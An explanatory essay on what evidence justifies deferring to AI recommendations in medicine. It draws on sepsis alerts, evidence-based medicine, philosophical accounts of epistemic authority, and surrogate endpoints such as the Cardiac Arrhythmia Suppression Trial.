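# Evidence standards for trusting AI judgments in high-stakes decisions

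## What deferring to an AI means, and how medicine ranks evidence

An evidence standard is a rule, written or unwritten, about how much proof people should have before they act on a claim. Criminal courts apply one to guilt, and drug regulators apply one to new medicines. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make similarly serious recommendations when they flag hospital patients for urgent treatment, mark suspicious spots on scans and propose prescription renewals. In the United States no single body checks these tools before they reach patients, and hospitals often have to validate them on their own, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Deference means acting on a recommendation because of its source, without working out the answer oneself. People constantly defer to doctors, pharmacists and weather forecasters, usually with good reason. It is harder to say what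 evidence would justify deferring to an AI system when a mistake could cause serious harm.

A few years ago, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, had to decide whether to follow an AI alert in the emergency department. The hospital's system had flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not keeping up, and warned that the usual amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid. The hospital declined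 to comment, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done.

The order depended on two claims, that the woman probably had sepsis and that a patient with sepsis should get fluids at once. The alert was evidence only for the first. She may well have had sepsis, but the fluids could still have been wrong for her. To judge the alert, Hart would have needed to know how many flagged patients turn out to have sepsis, how many septic patients the system misses, and whether anyone had checked these figures in people on dialysis. He would also have needed to know what data the system receives. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that such models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

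Overall accuracy is not enough to decide whose judgment to follow in a disagreement. In a hypothetical example, a system and a nurse each judge whether 1,000 patients have sepsis. The system gets 900 right, the nurse gets 850 right, and they disagree about 150. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the system must be right in 100 of those cases and the nurse in 50. Always following the system would produce 50 more correct judgments than the nurse makes alone, but it would also replace 50 of her correct judgments with wrong ones. If many of those 50 cases share a feature that the nurse can observe but that is missing from the system's data, she does best to follow the system in general and rely on her own judgment when that feature is present.

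### Three degrees of deference

In the mildest form of deference, a clinician weighs the AI's advice as one more finding alongside the examination and laboratory results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built for this use. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language, checks the record of a visit while the clinician fills it in. A green mark signals no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which she may open or ignore. A red alert requires her to view and acknowledge it before continuing, but she still makes the decision.

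A stronger form of deferring is following by default, where the recommendation stands unless somebody has a reason to stop it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, once drew blood from a patient because of a sepsis alert that she doubted. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports her saying that she would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. The test came back negative, which proves little by itself because even a good alert is sometimes wrong. UC Davis responded that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards. Both accounts may be accurate, since advice becomes a default wherever staff believe that overriding it is riskier for them than complying.

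Deference is greatest when people let the system act without review. Utah is approaching this point with prescription renewals. A chatbot from the company Doctronic confirms a patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks that a valid prescription exists. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which physicians review the output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every refill and the company expected to automate fully soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt to the pilot.

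The American Medical Association (AMA) draws similar lines for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts autonomous software into three levels. At the first, a clinician must accept or reject each recommendation. At the second, the action goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it in time. At the third, the software starts treatment by itself and continues until a clinician intervenes. These levels describe what a clinician can do, but a hurried clinician may accept every recommendation at the first level without weighing any of them.

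The more people defer to an AI system, the stronger the evidence for it needs to be. A clinician who weighs the system's advice can catch some errors with her own knowledge. If she follows the advice by default, she needs evidence that the system tends to be right when it disagrees with her. If nobody reviews the advice, every error reaches a patient, so the evidence also has to cover uncommon errors.

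### Why medicine began to rank its evidence

Doctors once deferred mainly to other doctors. In Clearer Thinking's *Evidence-Based Medicine and its discontents (with Gordon Guyatt)* (2025), Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada recalled that physicians relied on their own experience, their mentors' experience, and physiologic reasoning, which means predicting what a treatment will do from how the body works. Guyatt introduced the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991. In November 1992, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, which he chaired, presented the approach to a wide medical readership as a new paradigm in *Evidence-Based Medicine*.

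The group began with a junior doctor whose patient, a 43-year-old man, has just had his first seizure and fears another. In the old way, a senior colleague tells her that the risk is high but cannot put a number on it, and she passes this on to the patient. In the new way, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search, finds 25 articles, and checks that the most relevant one meets the criteria for a sound study of prognosis. She can then tell him that his risk of another seizure is between 43% and 51% within a year, and that it will probably be below 20% once he has gone 18 months without one.

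The group objected to doctors treating unsystematic experience or physiologic reasoning as sufficient evidence. Both had done great damage. Doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, reasoning that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. They were using an early measure as a substitute for the outcome that mattered. Randomised trials showed that the drugs killed people. *Progress in evidence-based medicine* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2017) puts the death toll above the number of Americans who died in the Vietnam War. Doctors also prescribed hormone replacement therapy to millions of healthy women in the hope of protecting their hearts, until trials showed that it didn't protect them and that it increased breast cancer.

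Evidence-based medicine spread fast. Two article titles contained the phrase in 1992, and by 1997 more than 1,000 articles had used it, according to *History of Medicine* (2013). Critics complained of "cookbook" medicine that would override the doctor at the bedside. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues replied in *Evidence based medicine* (1996) with what became the standard definition, "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in deciding about the care of individual patients. They placed clinical expertise beside research because somebody has to decide whether a finding applies to a particular patient, and they counted the patient's preferences as part of the decision. Hart used this kind of expertise when he objected to the fluids without disputing that they help most patients with sepsis.

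In 1992 the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group put a "much lower value on authority" and expected physicians to judge what experts told them by assessing the studies themselves. Djulbegovic and Guyatt concede that a decade of teaching showed few clinicians would ever acquire the skills, and that those who did would seldom have the time. Evidence-based medicine then turned to systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, and to guidelines built on them. Most doctors therefore defer again, but to sources whose methods other people can inspect. Deference to an AI system could be justified in the same way if someone competent has inspected its methods.

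### Confounding and randomisation

Guyatt's simplest example of misleading evidence is that people die more often in hospital than outside it. This doesn't mean people should avoid hospitals, because hospital patients are sicker to begin with. Sickness here is a confounder, a factor that affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and half of 2,000 patients are severely ill with a 25% risk of death, while the other half are mildly ill with a 5% risk. Doctors treat 800 of the severe patients and 200 of the mild ones. Among the 1,000 treated patients, 200 severe and 10 mild patients die, or 21%. Among the 1,000 untreated, 50 severe and 40 mild patients die, or 9%. The treatment therefore appears to more than double the death rate. If doctors had instead treated 800 of the mild patients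 and 200 of the severe ones, it would have appeared to cut the death rate by more than half.

If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, each group will contain about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. If the treatment does nothing, about 15% of each group will die. If it prevents a fifth of deaths, about 12% of treated patients will die, compared with 15% of untreated patients. Had the doctors chosen whom to treat, those rates would have been 16.8% and 9%, and the treatment would still have looked harmful despite saving lives.

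Without randomisation, researchers can correct only for factors that were recorded. If severity was recorded, for example, they can compare severe patients with other severe patients and mild with mild. Randomisation also tends to balance unrecorded factors, because a coin toss doesn't depend on any feature of the patient. Chance can still leave the groups uneven, though less so as they grow. Trials express the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

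A hospital faces the same problem if it compares patients whose nurses followed an AI alert with patients whose nurses overrode it. Nurses tend to override an alert when the patient looks well. The record doesn't include how the patient looks, so the system never received that information and the analyst cannot adjust for it.

This reasoning produced the evidence hierarchy, which textbooks usually draw as a pyramid. In the early version that Djulbegovic and Guyatt reproduce, randomised trials are at the top, followed by cohort studies and case-control studies. Cohort studies follow people who did and did not receive a treatment, without researchers assigning it. Case-control studies compare the past of people who had the outcome with that of people who did not. Case series and single case reports, which have no comparison group, rank below these, followed by animal research, laboratory research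 and, at the bottom, expert experience. Many versions, including the one in StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, add systematic reviews at or near the top. Djulbegovic and Guyatt call it a mistake to rank reviews above trials, since a review is a way of summarising studies and can just as well summarise case reports. Critics objected almost at once that trials can also be badly run, a problem that later grading systems such as GRADE try to address.

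### From an accurate test to a healthier patient

The pyramid ranks evidence about treatments. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that measuring a diagnostic test's accuracy requires a cross-sectional study of patients suspected of having the disease, not a randomised trial. An AI alert resembles a test in that it classifies patients, and a treatment in that people use it to change patients' care. Fryback and Thornbury (1991) had already connected the two in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* by arranging studies of medical imaging on six levels, which apply to a sepsis alert as follows.

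| Level | What a study has to establish | What it would measure for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The output is sound and reproducible | Error rate; same score from the same record |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The output matches the patient's true condition | Share of septic patients flagged (sensitivity); share of others left unflagged (specificity) |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Clinicians change their view of the case | Diagnoses with and without the alert |
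| 4. Patient management | Clinicians change what they do | Antibiotics, fluids or tests ordered |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients fare better | Deaths, organ failure, quality of life |
| 6. Society | The benefit justifies the cost | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. An accurate alert achieves nothing if nurses ignore it or have already spotted the same patient. UC Davis Health tried a chest-worn sensor called BioButton for about a year and then dropped it. Beebe said it did so because nurses were catching the sickest patients much faster than the device did, and the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

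An AI benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases with agreed answers, belongs at level 2. It is often a weak form of level 2 because the cases are written descriptions and no patient is present. A trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the system and then counts deaths belongs at level 5. A study that randomly assigns doctors to diagnose written cases with or without AI advice belongs only at level 3, despite being randomised, because it measures how the doctors' diagnoses change.

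Most published evidence on medical AI ranks low on this scale. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had any evidence at level 3 or above, which covers everything from changed diagnoses to economic analyses, so the share with proof of benefit to patients must be smaller. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. The search ended before results from large breast-screening trials appeared, but the team considered such evidence still uncommon outside breast imaging.

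### Slow, rare and disputed outcomes

Level 5 evidence is the most persuasive evidence a clinician can have about a system, but for many decisions she cannot get it in time, or at all.

Some outcomes take months or years to appear. When a radiologist or an AI system clears a mammogram, that judgment is tested by whether a cancer appears before the next screening round, known as an "interval cancer". *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of studies in the field, gave its top grade to a large randomised trial by Lång and colleagues, but noted that the analysis under review did not report interval cancers, the trial's primary endpoint. Neither trials nor daily experience can supply such outcomes quickly, so people have to decide using earlier measures. By the time the outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the system.

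Others are rare. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incident in roughly the first three months. Neither result is good evidence about the rate of an uncommon but grave error, such as renewing a drug that has become dangerous in combination with another. If that error happened once in 10,000 renewals, there would be only about a 12% chance of finding even one case among the 1,250 patients subject to review under the plan. Benchmarks and pilots contain too few such cases to estimate their rate by counting, and a randomised trial would need more than 200,000 patients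 in each group for a good chance of detecting that the harm had doubled.

In a third kind of decision, the outcomes may be common and prompt, but people still disagree about which is better. Guyatt's example is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but raise the risk of serious bleeding. Almost every patient accepts the drug when the reduction in stroke is large, but when it is small, some accept and others refuse given the same facts. Without agreement, there is no reference standard (the answer that a study treats as correct), so a benchmark could score an AI system only against somebody's preference. A trial could still count the strokes and bleeds, but it couldn't settle how many bleeds a patient should risk to avoid one stroke.

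## Arguments for and against trusting a system whose reasons cannot be checked

When outcomes arrive too late or too rarely to show whether advice is good, people often judge it by its reasons. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasoning and look for a gap. This seldom works with medical AI. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, can produce a risk score that even its designers cannot explain.

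Philosophers have debated when to accept a verdict without checking the reasons behind it, mostly with human experts in mind, but their arguments can apply to machines too. Linda Zagzebski, whose account of authority shaped the recent debate, counts even thermometers as authorities, as Baril points out in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of authority without anyone having to show that it is an expert.

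### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

According to the preemption view, an authority's verdict takes the place of one's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Zagzebski adapted it to belief in 2012. *Epistemic Authority*, a handbook chapter (Jäger 2022), quotes her as saying that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for or against it. A clinician who accepts a sepsis alert in this way may still notice the patient's temperature, but she no longer counts it as evidence about sepsis.

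The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you can match its accuracy by always following it, but you will do worse if you sometimes follow your own judgment instead. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a clinician is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will both be right in 720 and both wrong in 20. They will disagree in the other 260, where the system will be right in 180 and the clinician in 80. The clinician will get 900 cases right if she always follows the system, but only 850 if she follows it in a random half of their disagreements.

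She can get more than 900 verdicts right by overriding the system when she notices something missing from its data, but only if she is right in more than half of those cases. Suppose she overrides it in 60 of the 260 disagreements. If she is right in 45 of them, she gains 45 correct verdicts and loses 15, which brings her to 930. If she is right in only 20, she ends up with 880 and would have done better to defer.

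Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove a general version of this. It assumes that the system is more accurate than the human and that the human never departs from a verdict they share. The pair then outperforms the system alone if and only if

P(system wrong | human overrides it) > ½.

In the example, the odds in any disagreement favour the system by 180 to 80. The clinician's observation therefore justifies an override only if it is more than 2.25 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. Many true and relevant observations will fail that test. In practice, clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right in four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed.

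Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a version of preemption that is consistent with this example, even though the clinician does best by keeping some of her own reasons. In this version, an expert's verdict replaces only the reasons that the expert has already considered. If a sepsis score already reflects the patient's low blood pressure, a nurse who adds the blood pressure to the score counts it twice. But she can still take into account a catheter that is missing from the system's data.

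Grundmann thinks experts have typically considered whatever evidence a layperson has. That assumption is weaker when a clinician uses an AI system that works only from the patient's record. Even if the record mentions dialysis, the system may have learned from too few dialysis patients to weigh that fact correctly. Without running a trial, a hospital can at least find out which data the system receives.

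The rival position is the total evidence view, which holds that people should weigh an authority's verdict heavily alongside their own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this view to AI systems. He argues that preemption is riskier with a machine than with a human expert because a machine shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and because its statistical success encourages users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. He also worries that clinicians who stop weighing evidence will lose the skill to notice errors.

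Lange turns the view into a rule of deference with four exceptions. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is close to Grundmann's position. The fourth exception is very easy to meet, because a clinician can find some unrecorded detail about almost any patient. Such a detail gives her grounds to pause, but an override still has to meet the 2.25 threshold.

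The two views differ more clearly on how confident the clinician should be. When the clinician and the system in the example agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the system is right in 69%. A clinician who sets her own judgment aside would be 90% confident in both situations. One who keeps it would usually reach the same verdict but would know when to order another test before starting a dangerous treatment. The gap between 97% and 69% shrinks if she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when both rely on the same record. On this point the total evidence view is stronger, although it is harder for a busy clinician to follow.

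### Reliability in place of reasons

All of this assumes that the 90% figure is correct. Computational reliabilism is an account of what could justify believing such a figure, and the outputs behind it, without following the system's reasoning. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. Its central idea, which they took from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, a good espresso gives you reason to expect another tomorrow only if the machine is reliable and the first cup wasn't luck.

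Durán and Formanek accept four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observation
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result
- the history of similar methods, including their failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic

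They also require reasons to trust the checks. For example, an accuracy figure for a sepsis alert is only as reliable as the method used to determine which patients had sepsis. Each check may need another to support it, and they admit that they cannot tell where this sequence of checks ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, benchmarking and the handling of data. The second is the system's connection to established science, such as whether its categories correspond to anything the relevant field recognises. The third is scrutiny by a wider community through replication, testing and debate. He does not rank the indicators or say how many are enough, so a hospital could not use the list as a pass/fail test.

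Durán's main example shows why he wants more than accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing from someone's face that the person was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not based on knowledge of either.

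Most readers will agree with him about the case, but the case is awkward for a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network did keep sorting new people correctly, the theory would seem to justify believing it. Durán's second type of indicator makes better sense as evidence about whether accuracy will last. A high score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on the next when nobody can say why faces should carry the information. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) raises a related worry, that a model with over 90% accuracy may justify a belief without providing knowledge. It appeals to a "safety" condition, under which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it.

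### Medicine's own unexplained treatments

Defenders of opaque systems can point out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinicians' own judgment is often just as hard to inspect. A doctor who adjusts a treatment because a patient is older and sicker than the people in the trials may be unable to say how she weighed those facts, and an equally qualified colleague might weigh them differently.

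Plausible explanations have led to harm in other cases besides the drugs for irregular heartbeats. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying.

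Defenders of AI systems whose reasons cannot be checked argue that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than explanation where causes are only partly understood, as in much of medicine. Choosing a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning means that more patients get a wrong answer. Defenders would still restrict each system to the specific task on which it had proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and would test it against ordinary care before clinicians relied on it.

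One objection is that the more accurate system will not always lead to better decisions. Suppose an explainable system gets 870 of 1,000 cases right, and clinicians use its explanations to correct 50 of its 130 errors but wrongly override 10 of its correct answers. The clinicians and the system together get 910 cases right, compared with 900 for an opaque system whose errors nobody can spot. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help clinicians this much.

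The comparison with aspirin has a weakness too. Drug trials measure a drug's effect on patients, which accuracy studies do not. A drug also stays chemically the same and acts on bodies that work in broadly similar ways across different places. A sepsis alert depends on which tests a hospital orders, how quickly staff enter the results and which patients they choose to examine. Any of these can change even if the software does not.

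### Mechanisms and the limits of a result

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation between cause and effect and a mechanism that could account for it. In *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, Williamson acknowledges that this view conflicts with present-day evidence-based medicine, but argues that it gives a better account of how people discover causes. A correlation describes the patients researchers studied. Knowing what produced it helps people judge which changes would make it disappear.

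A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows what can go wrong when a system's reasons are unknown. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct under existing care, because hospitals typically sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, it would have denied asthma patients the treatment that made their low scores correct. More testing on records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since the pattern was real in those records.

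Defenders of accuracy over explanation can fairly reply that nobody had validated the network for deciding who needs intensive care. Their rule would have prevented the mistake if the hospital had recognised that this task differs from predicting deaths under current care, but recognising the difference takes some knowledge of mechanism.

The breast surgery and the vitamin trial are still good reasons not to accept a plausible mechanism in place of results. Mechanistic evidence is safer to use as a reason to doubt a system than as a reason to trust it. A doctor who knows why asthma patients survived has good reason to distrust the score in a hospital that treats them differently, even if she has no data from that hospital. A plausible explanation of why the system should work well there would be a weaker reason to trust it.

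Current explanation methods supply only part of this evidence. LIME, a popular method, makes small changes to the details of a case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. In an example Durán discusses, LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted towards a system's diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. This helps explain the program's output but does not establish whether those symptoms indicate flu in this patient. Durán considers it circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

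Some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, go further and alter parts of a network to see which ones change its output. Such experiments can reveal a mechanism in Russo and Williamson's sense, but again the mechanism is inside the program. A large language model can also write out reasons for its advice, but these may have little to do with how it reached that advice.

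Knowledge of the program becomes useful when someone combines it with knowledge of patients. The discovery about asthma depended both on finding that the diagnosis lowered the pneumonia score and on the doctors' knowledge of where those patients went after admission. An explanation method can show a clinician what a system relies on, and she may then recognise when relying on it would be a mistake. The method is much less useful where nobody understands the disease well enough to do this.

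Explanations can also mislead their readers. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that most such explanations only approximate how a system works, but argues that they can still make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available information shows it to be wrong. They would rather tell users how reliable the system is on the case at hand, or offer alternative diagnoses to consider. The first is hard to do because reliability can only be measured across many cases.

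### Choosing the class of cases

A system's accuracy is always its accuracy on some class of cases, and every patient belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data alone cannot remove it, because researchers can observe how often something happens in a large enough group but never one person's probability. The elderly woman whom Adam Hart treated in Nevada, for example, was an emergency patient, a dialysis patient and a dialysis patient with very low blood pressure, and a sepsis alert might have a different error rate in each group.

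The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates this rule with a patient who has jaundice. But narrow classes contain few cases. Suppose an alert was right in 9,000 of 10,000 test cases, in 70 of the 100 that involved dialysis, and in 3 of the 6 that involved both dialysis and very low blood pressure. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 89% to 91% for the whole group and 60% to 78% for dialysis patients. For the last group, the one most like the woman in Nevada, the interval is 12% to 88%, which gives almost no information about how accurate the alert is in such cases.

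*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because people can decide which groups matter to them and choose a prediction method that is calibrated on those groups. In each group, events given a 70% chance would then happen about 70% of the time. This is sound advice for a hospital with many dialysis patients, which can insist on separate figures for them. It doesn't help with groups that are too small to test or that nobody can identify from the records. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from an algorithm's training data, even the most sophisticated algorithm may be unable to replace them. A researcher who has only those data also cannot check how accurate the system is for patients who share a feature the data don't record.

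The class also depends on where people use the system. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It appeared to succeed in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. Given this disagreement, the American record was not enough to decide whether to believe the system or the local doctors. The disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, since practice differs between countries and the doctors may have been mistaken.

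Cases are often hard because they combine features in unusual ways, so hard cases are especially likely to fall outside any tested class. A good average can hide very poor performance on them. If nine cases in ten are easy and a system gets 95% of those right, it can get only 45% of the hard ones right and still score 90% overall. The clinician's 80% is also an average, and she may have seen too few hard cases to know how far to trust her own judgment on them.

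## Early measures that stand in for slow outcomes

Nobody can calculate a system's accuracy until they know the outcome of each case. When that would take years, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Oncologists check whether a tumour shrinks before they can know whether the patient will live longer, and AI developers use benchmark scores in a similar way. Medicine has used surrogates long enough to learn a good deal about when they fail. The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats.

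### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats, which begin before the main pumping chamber has filled. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone gives the heart an electric shock. Large population studies had associated 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths with irregular rhythms. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors concluded that the drugs would prevent deaths. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking them, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

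Some cardiologists had doubted this reasoning from the start. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. In Holman's account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials of such drugs had to count deaths. The chairman had company support and repeatedly headed off criticism of the surrogate. The FDA then accepted suppression of extra beats as enough, although several of its staff said this did not guarantee that patients would benefit. To doctors who had not attended, the result looked like an expert consensus.

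The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, tested the reasoning directly. From June 1987, its Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Investigators first tried the drugs, including a third called moricizine, on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and succeeded in 1,727. They randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure during treatment. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a statistical plan with a formal test for benefit and only an advisory limit for harm.

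In April 1989 the trial's safety board found, to its surprise, that encainide and flecainide were killing people. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on either drug had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial and continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they ended the moricizine part early too, because more moricizine patients were dying in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

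The investigators could not say why the drugs were lethal, but one clue is that the harm depended on the type of heart attack. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack and by 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave heart attack. Non-Q-wave heart attacks tend to leave more living muscle in the affected area, which suggests that the drugs became dangerous when living heart muscle ran short of blood. Flecainide has a good safety record in patients without structural heart disease, according to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*.

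A doctor relying on her own patients would probably have missed the harm. In the trial and its sequel, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. If she had compared patients who responded to a drug with those who did not, the drug would have looked like a success. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, so milder events would not have alerted her either. Relying on the surrogate could also mean missing a benefit. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after heart attacks for reasons apparently unrelated to the extra beats.

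### Prentice's criterion

In the year the trial stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, his main condition is

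P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once you know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment she received should not change your estimate of her outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

A hypothetical trial shows what can happen when the main condition fails. Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 take a drug that suppresses extra heartbeats. On placebo, the risk of death is 2% for patients with few extra beats and 10% for those with many. The drug raises the number of patients with few extra beats from 500 to 800, but through some other effect it also adds five percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

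| Extra beats | Placebo patients | Placebo deaths | Drug patients | Deaths predicted from the surrogate | Actual deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 500 | 10 (2%) | 800 | 16 | 56 (7%) |
| Many | 500 | 50 (10%) | 200 | 20 | 30 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 86 (8.6%) |

The drug reduces extra beats, which predict death well in both groups. Yet deaths rise from 60 to 86, although the drop in extra beats predicted a fall to 36. Prentice's condition fails because a patient with few extra beats has a 2% risk of death on placebo and a 7% risk on the drug.

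Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as its example. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule it out. Better surrogate results must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate result. The invented drug violates only the last condition. Checking that condition requires outcome data on the new treatment, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

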